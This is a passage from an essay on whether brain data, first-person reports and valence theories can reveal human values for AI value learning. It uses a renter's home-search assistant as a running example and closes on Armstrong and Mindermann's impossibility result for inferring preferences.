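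The categories turned out to describe how ready participants felt. In most trials they felt "steady readiness", and the shape seemed to confirm what they expected. In "fragmented readiness" they had tried to prepare, but tiredness or inner speech got in the way, and the shape came as a small surprise. In "unreadiness" the shape interrupted them mid-thought.

One participant, whose results Lutz and Thompson describe in detail, took about 300 milliseconds to respond when ready and 600 when unready. In the ready trials, rhythms at the front of his head synchronized before the shape appeared and stayed synchronized through the trial. In the unready trials, there was no stable pattern beforehand, and the rhythms at the front and back of his head became desynchronized when the shape appeared. In all four participants, fast rhythms of 30 to 70 cycles per second grew stronger during preparation,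 but only in trials where they said they were prepared.

The patterns differed widely between participants but stayed stable within each one over several days. The figures cover 154 ready trials and 38 unready ones for one participant, and the ready trials came from three recordings that all showed the same rise and fall at particular frequencies. This stability helps with repeating results for one person, but the variation makes it harder to compare people. Even if an assistant had learned the renter's pattern, her flatmate's might look different.

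Two of the four participants made themselves unready on purpose, by fantasising, making plans or picturing something, so their recordings may show the difference between preparing for a shape and deliberately doing something else. The researchers rightly kept those trials apart from spontaneous lapses, which leaves only two participants for the comparison closest to ordinary distraction.

Participants also gave their reports after pressing the button. Someone who noticed that she had been slow could conclude that she had been unready, much as people in Vogel's experiment worked out what they had chosen by watching the cursor. Her report would still match the earlier brain activity, since that activity helped make her slow. Researchers could check for this by comparing only trials with the same reaction time. If her reports still separated the brain patterns, she would have to be using something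 other than her speed.

The study carried out only half of Varela's proposal. The reports guided the analysis of the recordings, but the recordings didn't lead anyone to revise a report. Lutz and Thompson say such revisions might happen eventually, and cite work on epileptic seizures as a preliminary example.

They also answer the worry that training replaces ordinary experience with a new kind. They argue that if change always prevented people from understanding how they used to be, no adult could understand anything about her childhood. That is a fair reply to the claim that trained observers can *never* tell us about untrained experience. They accept that evidence is needed to settle how far results from trained people apply to everyone else, and a developer who wants to serve untrained renters would need to know.

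### DMT, minute by minute

"Steady readiness" is a thin description. It is easy to match to a recording but leaves out most of what the person could have said. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Neurophenomenology*, a practical guide for researchers, places accounts of experience on a continuum from thin to thick and warns of a trade-off between the two. In *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2019) started from much thicker descriptions.

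DMT is a short-acting psychedelic that can produce vivid visions and a sense of entering another world. Thirteen people received a placebo on their first visit and DMT a week later, in doses of 7 to 20 milligrams. They lay with their eyes closed for 20 minutes while the researchers recorded their EEG and asked them every minute how intense the experience was. The intensity peaked after two or three minutes.

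The next day a researcher gave each participant a micro-phenomenological interview. Participants' own intensity ratings helped them recall the sequence. The interviewer found three dimensions in all the accounts: visual, bodily, and emotional or metacognitive (which includes awareness of one's own mind). The same interviewer then scored the intensity of each dimension for every minute on a four-point scale, and the team correlated the scores with the EEG of 11 participants.

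They measured the strength of brain rhythms in several frequency bands, from delta (the slowest) through theta and alpha to beta. They also measured signal diversity, which is roughly how many different patterns appear when the recording is turned into a string of zeros and ones. Less predictable signals score higher.

| Dimension | Weaker as the score rose | Stronger as the score rose |
|---|---|---|
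| Visual | Alpha, beta | Delta, theta, signal diversity |
| Bodily | Beta | None |
| Emotional or metacognitive | Alpha, theta | Signal diversity |

The delta and theta results appeared only after the team had separated regular rhythms from the irregular background of the signal.

The correlations in the table may reflect the drug's overall rise and fall rather than links between particular brain activity and particular kinds of experience. DMT surges and fades, so almost anything it affects will rise or fall over the same 20 minutes, and any two such things will correlate. The researchers also tested only EEG measures that had already tracked the overall intensity ratings.

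A partial correlation would help. It estimates how closely the visual score $v$ and a brain rhythm $b$ are related once overall intensity $i$ is taken into account:

$$r_{vb\cdot i}=\frac{r_{vb}-r_{vi}\,r_{bi}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{vi}^2)(1-r_{bi}^2)}}$$

Suppose the visual score correlates at 0.72 with the rhythm and 0.9 with intensity, and the rhythm correlates at 0.8 with intensity. The top of the fraction is then $0.72-0.9\times0.8=0$. Despite their strong correlation, the visual score would add no information about the rhythm beyond the simple intensity rating.

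The theta result is some evidence that the scores contain more than this. Theta got stronger as the visual score rose and weaker as the emotional score rose, so the two scores can't both be copies of one curve. Perhaps the emotions lasted after the visions faded. The evidence for the bodily result is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.0496, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### When the interviewer also scores

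In this study, one person conducted the interviews, judged whether the accounts were valid, identified the three dimensions and assigned all the scores. Timmermann and colleagues did this deliberately. They think this follows Varela's principle that a researcher should validate first-person reports, and that it matches how micro-phenomenologists normally work.

Having the interviewer assign the scores has several advantages. A participant can give one number a minute during a DMT experience, but probably not three. The interviewer knows what a participant meant by "strong" because she could ask. She also applies one scale to everybody, whereas participants might score similar experiences differently. She took no part in the EEG analysis, so she could not have nudged the scores to fit the recordings.

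The drawback is that the interviewer's mistakes at each stage carry over to the next. If she concludes from the first few interviews that the experience has three dimensions, she may listen for them in the rest, accept the passages that contain them, and then score those passages. She also knew that every participant had taken a drug whose effects surge and fade, and she had the intensity ratings. When a participant remembered little about minute nine, she could have filled in the score from the curve she expected. Nobody else scored the interviews, so there is no measure of agreement between scorers.

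The team could fix most of these problems with little extra work. Two other people could score the transcripts without seeing the intensity ratings, and the team could report how well all three scorers agreed. A second interviewer, as in Hurlburt and Heavey's reliability check, would help test the accounts behind the scores. Participants could also score their own transcripts, which would show whether the interviewer's common scale had corrected their differences or erased them.

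Going back to questionnaires wouldn't solve the problem. Glennon, Bird and colleagues (2025), in *How to set up a psychedelic study*, point out that a standard scale asks people how much "ego-dissolution" they experienced, a leading question that assumes a loss. Many people describe the same change as a feeling of connection. Glennon and colleagues recommend using micro-phenomenology and experience sampling, and combining reports with brain imaging.

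### Turning a description into a model

Computational neurophenomenology uses a mathematical model to link the description to the recording. *From Generative Models to Generative Passages* (Ramstead, Seth and colleagues, 2022) uses generative models, which represent how hidden causes produce the data that someone receives. Making sense of the data means running the model in reverse to infer the causes, such as inferring from a sound that a motorbike probably made it. Phenomenologists call the way an object comes to appear to someone as the thing it is "constitution", and Ramstead and colleagues propose to model constitution as this kind of inference.

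They take no position on whether experience is really physical. They note that Husserl would probably have opposed the project, since he thought science presupposes truths about experience and so cannot be their source. For example, he held that any sound a person hears must have a pitch, a timbre and an intensity. A model can be consistent with this truth by including all three, but in his view no one could use a model to discover or refute it.

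*Beyond the reducing valve*, a later review, describes features of experience as settings of a model that researchers can adjust. In work by Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues, higher levels of the model represent the person's attention and her awareness of it. Their 2025 paper, *Deep computational neurophenomenology*, uses models of this layered kind to link how an experience unfolds, and not just what it is of, with behaviour and brain activity. For the renter, the assignments might go like this:

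| Part of her experience | Part of the model |
|---|---|
| Hearing a motorbike | The estimated cause of the sound |
| Bracing herself for a loud one | The prior, an estimate made before the sound arrives |
| How closely she is listening | The precision of the sound, or how much the model trusts it |
| Being startled | The prediction error, the gap between expectation and sound |
| Noticing that her mind had wandered | A higher level's estimate of where her attention is |

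In the simplest case, the model combines the expected loudness $\mu$ with the incoming loudness $x$ according to their precisions $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_x$:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\pi_\mu\,\mu+\pi_x\,x}{\pi_\mu+\pi_x}$$

Suppose she expects a loudness of 8 out of 10 and the sound is a 4. If her expectation has a precision of 3 and the sound has a precision of 1, she will hear a 7. If she listens closely and the sound's precision rises to 9, she will hear a 5. She would also hear a 5 if she listened less closely, giving the sound a precision of 3, but had a weaker expectation, with a precision of 1. The researchers therefore can't tell from the loudness she reports whether she was listening hard or barely expecting anything, but they could tell from her description. Under the model, she should also be more certain when she listens hard, because the precisions add up to 12, than when she barely expects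 anything, because they add up to 4, and the researchers can ask her about that too.

A framework this flexible could describe almost any experience after the fact, so it matters what would count as failure. I would not count it a success that someone had found a term in the model for everything the renter said. Three results should count against an assignment:

- The term does no work. If a model without the attention level predicts new reaction times and recordings equally well, there is no reason to keep that level.
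- The term moves the wrong way. In trials where people say they were distracted, the precision that researchers estimate from their behaviour should be lower.
- Someone else's assignment fits as well. If "bracing herself" could equally be the prior or the precision, the data haven't supported either reading.

Another possible test for visual experience uses artificial images, which according to *Beyond the reducing valve* are now good enough to compare directly with what people see. Researchers could adjust a model to mimic an altered state, then ask someone who had been in that state whether its images looked right. They should include images from a wrongly adjusted model, because otherwise people may accept any image that is strange enough.

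Ramstead et al. and Sandved-Smith et al. each present a method. Neither paper shows that a model built from descriptions predicts new recordings better than one built without them, which is the result that would make the approach useful outside the field.

### Forecasting what crowds will choose

None of these studies was about values. The research that comes closest uses no descriptions and tests whether brain activity can predict what people will choose.

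Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, had 30 people decide whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website while lying in a brain scanner. Activity in two brain regions predicted what each participant chose. Of the two, only the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in anticipating rewards, showed activity that also forecast which projects raised their money from the public online weeks later. The participants' own ratings and choices did not forecast this. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study.

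Later work has mostly supported the idea, though not every detail. Lester Tong and colleagues, including Genevsky and Knutson, reported in 2020 that brain activity at the start of a video helped forecast how often and how long people watched it on YouTube, beyond what conventional measures could do. For *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021), Mirre Stallen, Nicholas Borg and Knutson scanned 34 people as they followed share prices. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast whether a price would rise or fall, and activity in the anterior insula, which is associated with unpleasant arousal, forecast whether it would change direction. A preregistered replication with 39 other people and different shares reproduced only the insula result.

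Surprisingly, brain activity in 30 people could forecast a market better than the same people's choices could. Genevsky and Knutson's explanation is that a choice mixes an early emotional response, which people tend to share, with later considerations specific to each person. Someone might feel drawn to a film project but decline to fund it because she has just paid her rent. Personal reasons like this add noise to a forecast of what the wider market will fund.

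The renter's assistant must above all account for her rent, her sister's address and her night shifts. A signal that generalises well from 30 strangers to a market does so because it leaves out such individual differences. A letting agency could use it to choose photographs that get more clicks, but it would be a poor guide to which flat this renter should see.

A brain response that forecasts which videos people will watch would be a poor guide to values, even across a group, because it would also forecast the viewing people later regret. In these studies, brain responses predict behaviour better than self-report does, which makes them useful evidence about behaviour but not necessarily about values.

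### A brain signature of pain

Pain is a better test of whether brain data can provide evidence about what matters to a person, because most people want to avoid it and researchers can control its cause. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Tor Wager, Lauren Atlas and colleagues scanned people's brains while applying heat to their arms. They used machine learning to find a pattern of activity across the brain that predicted how much pain people reported. The four studies included 114 healthy participants in total.

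| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Painful heat against warmth, anticipated pain and remembered pain | 20 | At least 94% sensitivity and specificity |
| Painful heat against warmth, in new people | 33 | 93% sensitivity and specificity |
| Physical pain against the pain of romantic rejection | 40 | 85% sensitivity, 73% specificity |
| Response after a strong opioid painkiller | 21 | Substantially weaker |

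Sensitivity is the share of painful cases that the signature identifies, and specificity is the share of other cases that it rules out. For rejection, both rose to 95% when the researchers only had to say which of two states in the same person was painful.

That improvement suggests that the signature is best at tracking changes in one person's pain. Xiaochun Han, Yoni Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, found that it tracked these changes very well, with an effect size of 1.45, but differences between people only moderately, at 0.49. Its reliability was 0.84 within a day, where 1 is perfect, and 0.46 over a month, though each person in the one-month study supplied only five trials. A brain scan therefore doesn't remove the problem of comparing the renter's eight out of ten with her flatmate's.

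Placebos provide a harder test, because they change what people say about their pain without changing the heat. In *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018), Matthias Zunhammer, Ulrike Bingel and Wager combined data from 20 studies and 603 people. Placebos reduced reported pain moderately, with an effect size of 0.66, but the effect size for the reduction in the signature's response was only 0.08.

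People on a placebo may feel nearly as much pain as before and report less out of politeness, or they may actually feel less, through brain processes that the signature doesn't cover. Neither the signature nor the reports can show which explanation is right. The second seems more likely to me for at least some of the effect, since Wager's team trained the signature on pain from heat and had no reason to expect it to capture every way that pain can vary.

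### Whether a marker can correct the reports it learned from

This is an instance of a general difficulty. If researchers train a brain marker to predict people's reports, it will learn their errors as well. Let $h$ be how much pain someone feels, and let her report be $r=h+e$, where $e$ is her error. Given brain activity $x$, an ideal marker trained on reports would produce

$$E[r\mid x]=E[h\mid x]+E[e\mid x]$$

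A brain marker trained to predict people's pain reports can be steadier than any single report, because errors unrelated to brain activity average out. But if everyone understates their pain by two points, the marker will too. If anxious people exaggerate their pain and their anxiety shows up in the scan, the marker may learn to exaggerate for anxious people. Because the marker can reproduce errors in the reports, its agreement with them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

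The best reply is that science has overcome this kind of circularity before. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists developed thermometers when they had nothing better to check them against. They started with sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly matched those sensations, and then used the instruments to correct them. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without needing to know the true temperature. He compared thermometers of the same type and rejected the type if their readings differed.

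Several flawed measures can even reveal how flawed each one is. Suppose researchers have pain reports (1), a brain marker (2), and how much people will pay to avoid the heat (3). If all three depend on the same felt pain and their errors are independent, the share of variation in the reports that comes from felt pain is

$$\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between two measures. With correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the answer is 75%, and nobody has had to observe the pain directly.

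The assumption of independent errors fails if researchers trained the marker on reports and it shares some of the reports' errors. The correlation between the two will then be too high. If the shared errors raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, the formula gives 90%, which makes the reports look more trustworthy. A marker helps most when researchers train it on something else, such as the temperature of the heat or the dose of a painkiller, and only then compare it with what people say. However, a marker trained on temperature may miss whatever makes the same heat hurt one person more than another.

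So the reply works for pain to the extent that researchers can study it without relying on reports. They can apply more heat, give an opioid, or watch what people do to escape. With the renter's concern for quiet, they could vary the noise and see what she pays to avoid it, to help measure how unpleasant she finds it. Nobody knows how to vary what she considers important on reflection. Developers would have to train a scanner to recognise her values using what she told them, and it would be easier to ask her again.

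## Pleasantness as a proposed basis for measuring values

Several philosophers and AI researchers think the brain builds values out of valence or stores them in it. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a mental state is. Brain scans can track changes in one example, how much something hurts, but nobody can do the same for what a person considers important.

This idea appeals to people who want a technical definition of value. The renter can feel valence, since silence is pleasant to her and a sudden bang is unpleasant, and valence seems to guide her choices. It also seems to have a sign and a size, so a developer could write it as a number, and an assistant could then weigh quiet against living near her sister. The claim is only that brains produce values this way, whether or not the values are correct, so it doesn't depend on the argument that introspection shows pleasure to be good.

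However, *Appraising Valence* (Colombetti 2005) points out that emotion researchers use "valence" for the positive or negative character of both a whole emotion and its various aspects, and that confusing these leads to mistakes. The renter's indignation at the letting agent feels unpleasant and concerns something bad, but it may drive her towards the agent's office, and she may rather enjoy composing her complaint. Anyone who wants to give her indignation a single sign has to say which of these aspects determines it. Colombetti also questions whether emotions divide into exclusive opposites.

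### What valence might represent

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, starts from an account he takes to be widely accepted among scientists. When a motorbike passes the renter's window, her brain appraises the noise. The appraisal speeds up her heart, starts her moving to shut the window, and makes the noise feel bad. This bad feeling is the valence. It doesn't cause her first urge to move, because both come from the appraisal. Valence instead lets her compare options by imagining them, corrects her expectations when something turns out better or worse than she thought, and draws her attention to things that matter.

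Carruthers's own theory, evaluativism, is that valence represents how good or bad something is. It does this without concepts, much as an infant or an animal can see that one group of dots is larger than another without having the concept of number. More exactly, he thinks valence represents adaptive value. Natural selection fixed the value of some things, such as food for a hungry person or damage to the body, and people learn to attach value to whatever predicts them.

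Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend a rival theory, reflexive imperativism, on which valence is a command. A pleasant experience carries the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Evaluativists think the renter's displeasure is about the traffic, while imperativists think it is about her hearing the traffic. Carruthers argues that if valence lies behind every decision, then on the imperativist view people only ever choose in order to have certain experiences, so a renter who moved to be near her sick father would be managing her own feelings.

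Carruthers has three main arguments against the rival theory:

- It is unnecessary. Valence carries information about adaptive value, and that is enough to explain its role in learning and choice.
- It predicts the wrong brain regions. A command to do something should show up in areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but valence signals appear mainly elsewhere, in networks that include the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes.
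- It gets attention wrong. People stare at a gruesome accident, although "less of me!" should make them look away.

Something other than valence could be holding people's gaze, which weakens the argument from attention. Barlassina also offers a counterexample in which a general and a saint both feel proud as a crowd applauds them, but only the general enjoys his pride. Carruthers replies that the saint makes two appraisals, since his deeds seem good to him but his pride in them seems bad.

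Carruthers doubts that introspection can tell the two theories apart, because on both of them people end up inclined to judge things good or bad and motivated to pursue or avoid them.

If Carruthers is right about what valence represents, it is a flawed measure of values. He gives the example of a person who gets food poisoning the morning after eating a chicken salad and feels strong disgust at chicken for weeks. Her disgust is real, but it isn't evidence of what she considers important. Beliefs also change valence. People enjoy a wine more when they expect it to be good, so a property agent who praises a flat beforehand could make the viewing more pleasant. Some valence is unconscious, so people's reports would miss it. Carruthers also doubts that positive and negative valence lie on a single line with zero in the middle, because largely separate brain networks handle them, though people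 can still trade one off against the other.

### Worley's model of aggregated valence

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, used to look for a mathematical version of phenomenology. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he explains that he came to think valence was central. He accepts much of Carruthers's evidence but thinks Carruthers has the explanation backwards, because representing value presupposes value, which is more complicated. Worley proposes that values are what it is like for a brain to add up its valence signals.

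His model can be written as follows. Let $x$ be a state of the world and $H(x)$ that state as the renter perceives it. Different control systems in her brain respond to it with valences $v_1$ to $v_n$, and a function $g$ combines these into one number:

$$P(x)=g\big(v_1(H(x)),\,\dots,\,v_n(H(x))\big)$$

She prefers whichever state has the higher $P$. Worley then defines an aligned AI system by relating its utility function, the score it tries to raise, to hers.

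The choice of $g$ can change which flat ranks higher. Suppose the courtyard flat gives her +4 for quiet and −3 for being cramped, while the main-road flat gives +7 for space and −5 for noise. If $g$ simply adds, the main-road flat wins by 2 to 1. If unpleasantness counts double, the courtyard flat wins by −2 to −3. Even if a scanner measured all four valences perfectly, the assistant still would not know which flat she preferred without knowing $g$. Developers would probably have to fit $g$ to her choices or her stated preferences, which is the kind of inference the model was supposed to improve on.

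*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) treats values as the inputs to a person's decisions, and preferences as patterns an observer sees in the results. Worley's best guess is that the inputs are valence, which the brain produces by minimising prediction error. The mechanism would work something like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a set point and sends a signal when they differ. A brain made of many such systems would feel good as they approached their set points.

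The term "prediction" is misleading here. If the bar below the renter's flat plays the same song at eleven every night, she can predict the noise perfectly and still hate it. Worley can say that her brain has a fixed set point for quiet and that the song departs from it. But a prediction she never revises, and tries to make true by moving house, is better described as a goal. The theory then has to explain where the goal came from, which minimising error doesn't do.

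Worley's first-person evidence is fairly thin. Through meditation, he became convinced that every experience comes with a positive, negative or neutral judgement, as the Buddhist account of feeling tone describes. His observation may be a good reason to look for such a signal, but it can't show that values consist of it. He describes the whole approach as a bet on future neuroscience.

### Sotala's map of feelings about concepts

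Sotala (2016) begins *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* by criticizing the use of preferences to define values. In one task, young children can point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they receive the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. A system that learned only from their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

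His alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. A reward is good in itself, while the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards:

$$V(s)=E\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

Here each $r$ is a later reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The feeling attached to each concept stores at least part of its value, and people come to care about some of these concepts for their own sake.

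Feelings spread from one concept to another much as this theory predicts. Sotala describes someone who is afraid of snakes, turns down trips to the zoo, and eventually becomes anxious about seeing people who might suggest one. Suppose a snake has a value of −10, and each bad experience moves the value of whatever came before it halfway towards the value of what followed. One visit takes the zoo from 0 to −5, and a friend's next invitation falls from 0 to −2.5. An assistant that mapped this person's feelings would find a mild dislike of the friend's invitations. That would describe the feelings accurately but badly understate how much the person valued the friend.

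Sotala's proposal makes more use of ordinary reports than Worley's does. He cites work by Benthin and colleagues in which the feelings high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. He would have an AI system find out what rewards a person, map her feelings about different concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. The system would also check its own actions against the map, so it couldn't rewrite her brain to make her easier to please unless that was acceptable under her existing values.

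Sotala acknowledges that the framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as when an addict takes a drug he wishes he didn't want, and that it isn't specific enough to make new predictions.

### Byrnes's signal for keeping or dropping a thought

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, uses the term "valence" differently in his *Valence series* of blog posts. He proposes that valence is a signal in the brain that determines whether a thought stays in mind. Suppose the renter thinks, "I could open the window now." If the signal is positive, she keeps the thought and may get up. If it is negative, another thought replaces it. Byrnes stresses that valence is different from pleasantness. Someone who is cold will climb the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting a sweater has positive valence.

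On this account only thoughts have valence, so the courtyard flat has none. The renter may like the thought of it as "the quiet flat" and, a minute later, dislike the thought of it as "the cramped flat". An interviewer who measured her response to one description would learn only how she reacts to that description.

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes calls valence the substance from which all desires, preferences and moral judgements are made. He compares it to atoms in bacteria, since knowing about atoms is necessary but far from sufficient for understanding bacteria. Valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as hunger or the wish to be liked, and spreads through learning to things as remote as justice for the oppressed.

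He defines a person's values as whatever she says they are when asked. He expects her to list things that sound good and that she likes to see in herself, and he thinks the list may have very little influence on what she does. In his view, saying "I care about my family" is an action, and the thought behind it is mostly about how the words will sound. He wouldn't call this lying, as long as she feels bad or makes excuses when she neglects her family.

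This is a useful warning about self-reports because it predicts that people will overstate the concerns that flatter them, even when they are completely sincere. It also means that Byrnes's theory, the most detailed of the four about how valence works, doesn't equate values with valence as a developer might hope.

### Johnson's search for a formula

Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute has the most ambitious aim, an exact mathematical definition of what makes an experience pleasant. He hypothesizes that if researchers could describe an experience completely as a mathematical object, its pleasantness would correspond to the object's symmetry. Researchers would need first-person reports to develop and test the definition, but an AI system could then apply it without more reports.

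Johnson distinguishes happiness from a utility function, which is an abstract description of goals. He thinks a formula for happiness could still make it easier to specify what an AI system should promote, if happiness is a large part of what people value. More modestly, he suggests that before acting, a system could estimate how its plan would affect the amount of pleasure in the world and treat a large predicted fall as a sign that something valuable would be lost.

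That check could be useful even to someone who thinks pleasure is only one value among many. But it can only detect plans that are bad because they feel bad, so it would rule out a plan that made everyone miserable but not one that kept everyone sedated and content.

### Whether alignment needs a theory of values

In comments on Worley's agenda, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people are confused about human values, but he didn't see why anyone had to resolve the confusion to build a system that respects those values. He said that he and his friends share the confusion, yet he still considers them more or less aligned with him. A superintelligent system like them sounded broadly fine to him.

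Worley replied with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone pursues it hard enough. On this view, Shah's friends are safe because they are too weak to get very far in pursuing their mistaken idea of what he wants. Worley expected that making a friend ten times more intelligent would do more harm than good. He compared such people to well-meaning rulers whose power magnifies their errors, and gave Stalin's collectivisation of farms as one example.

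Shah didn't share the intuition, and he thought Worley had asserted that the problem was severe without arguing for it. He said he judges his friends by much more than their behaviour, since he also knows how people work in general. With an AI system, he would want to know what its training encouraged and to question early versions while they were still simple enough to understand.

Shah seems right that a system can serve someone without a theory of values. The renter's sister could probably choose a good flat for her by knowing her, asking her questions, and accepting correction. Worley's worry applies more strongly to a system that acts on a large scale and is hard to correct. Even then, a theory of valence would help only if it were accurate, because a powerful system can pursue a mistaken theory as hard as any other bad measure.

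### Wanting without liking

All four proposals treat valence as a way to learn what people care about. This is complicated by the fact that pleasure and motivation don't always go together. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades separating the two, which he calls liking (closer to how good something tastes) and wanting (closer to appetite or craving). Different interventions can suppress either one and leave the other intact.

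Sotala cites an experiment by Tindell, Smith, Berridge and Aldridge (2009) that shows how wanting can appear before liking. It went roughly like this:

1. Rats learned that one signal came before a sugary taste and another before an intensely salty one, which they disliked.
2. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward. Its neurons fired strongly at the signal for sugar and much less at the signal for salt.
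3. They made the rats short of salt, a condition the animals had never experienced.
4. They presented the signals again without any taste. The neurons now fired strongly at the signal for salt, although the rats had only ever disliked what came after it.

Once the rats were short of salt, they also liked its taste. But their neurons' firing changed before they had tasted salt in that state, so their desire for it can't have come from remembering that they enjoyed it. A system that had recorded every pleasure in a rat's life would have predicted that it would keep avoiding salt. Sotala uses the result to show that the brain recalculates value to suit the body's needs. This fits his idea that feelings depend on context, but it also suggests that a record of past rewards is not enough to predict what an animal will want.

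Wanting and liking agreed in the end for these rats, so the experiment is weak evidence that the two can stay in conflict. Carruthers reports more direct evidence that animals and people can pursue something they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy, and that they can enjoy a sugar solution when they get it but make no effort to obtain it. The renter may be doing the first of these when scrolling through listings at one in the morning.

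A developer therefore has to decide whether to measure wanting or liking. Sotala chooses liking, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Byrnes's valence is closer to wanting. An assistant guided by wanting would respond to late-night scrolling in the opposite way from one guided by liking, and a brain scan can't determine which should guide it.

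### Unpleasant truths and painful duties

Some choices seem to go against both pleasure and craving. Suppose the renter's doctor has a test result that is probably bad, and the renter could do nothing about it. She expects that hearing it would make her miserable for months, but she asks to hear it anyway. Or suppose she takes the flat on the main road so that she can look after her father, who no longer recognises her. She dreads the evenings there, but she would make the same decision again.

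A defender of pleasure might say that she is avoiding guilt, which would feel worse than the evenings, and this may be true of some people. But suppose someone offered her a pill that would erase the guilt and any memory of having a father. If she refused it, as Carlsmith's Phoebe refused the experience machine, avoiding guilt could hardly be her only reason.

Byrnes has a better reply in the *Valence series*, where he says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. Something must have made the renter's thought of taking the flat positive overall, despite the grim evenings. Perhaps it was an idea of the kind of person she wants to be. Carruthers could add that her valence was not about her own feelings. Caring for her father seems good to her and, at the same time, the evenings seem bad.

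This answers the counterexamples, and the theory isn't empty, because Byrnes predicts that the brain contains a particular signal with particular effects on thought. But the reply makes valence less useful for measuring values. If every deliberate action has positive valence, then so does lighting a cigarette an hour after resolving to quit, and a developer couldn't use the signal to distinguish the smoker's values from his urges. The developer could use it mostly to predict what the smoker was about to do, and would still have to ask him which of his motives he stands behind.

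Charlie Steiner made a related point to Worley. He found it plausible that the brain uses a single currency to rate most decisions, but denied that this currency is what people mean by values. Similarly, a household may record its spending on medicine and on gambling in pounds, but knowing what a pound is doesn't reveal which spending the household would defend.

### Predictions that would separate the proposals

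The four theories are hard to compare because they use the same word for different things, but each could make a prediction that the others don't share.

| Proposal | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Worley | A brain measure of distance from set points that researchers have specified in advance predicts how people rank new options |
| Sotala | Among the things people do often, how much they like each one predicts which they stand by on reflection, and how much they want it adds little |
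| Byrnes | One brain signal tracks whether people keep or drop a thought, even when the plan is unpleasant, and a different signal tracks pleasantness |
| Johnson | A formula fixed beforehand identifies pleasant states in new people, without adjustment to their reports |

Sotala's prediction would be the easiest to test. Researchers could prompt people through the day, as in the study of everyday temptations, and ask separately how much they wanted to do what they were doing and how much they were enjoying it. A month later, participants would say which of these activities they wanted more of. If enjoyment predicted their answers much better than wanting did, an assistant would have some reason to give enjoyment more weight. Enjoyment would probably be a poor predictor for activities such as visiting a sick parent, and those cases would show where the proposal fails.

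Researchers could use a painkiller to test the idea that valence underlies all values. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes Carruthers, who cites evidence that Tylenol (paracetamol) blunts social suffering and pleasure as well as physical pain. Researchers could give it to a random half of their participants and a placebo to the rest, then ask everyone to rate how pleasant a quiet recording was, how important quiet was to them, and how important it was to look after their parents. If people judge importance by the valence they feel at the time, all three ratings should be lower in the painkiller group. If only the pleasantness rating were lower, people would seem to judge importance by something else.

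Sotala could answer that the participants were drawing on stored values, since he allows that people may go on caring about something after the original reward has stopped. He would then need to say how to measure the stored feeling without asking people what matters to them. The drug's effect is probably small, so the study would need many participants. Steady importance ratings would also mean little unless pleasantness ratings had clearly dropped.

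## Combining what people report with what they choose

No measure of valence can yet stand in for the renter's values, so a home-search assistant's main evidence is what she chooses and what she says. Her values can be inferred from her choices only if we already know how well she chooses. Many developers would nevertheless trust her choices more than her words, because she pays rent on the home she chooses but can say what she likes for free.

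### One choice, opposite values

Suppose the renter takes the courtyard flat. Here are two explanations:

- She likes quiet, and she picks the flat she likes best.
- She likes noise, and she picks the flat she likes least.

Both predict this choice and every other choice she will make between a quiet flat and a noisy one. If $R$ scores how much she wants each option $a$, then

$$\arg\max_a R(a)=\arg\min_a\,[-R(a)]$$

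The second explanation is absurd, but her choices can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The proof assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

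When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour alone. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
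- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, so she never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, so she always picks the worst option.

A believable account would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her biases in detail, such as how much the first rent she sees shifts her later judgements, and why the same bias affects her more with some goods than with others. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a believable account from its opposite, since reversing both the planner and the reward function barely lengthens the program.

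Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about believable accounts as a conjecture. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct account is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the correct account.

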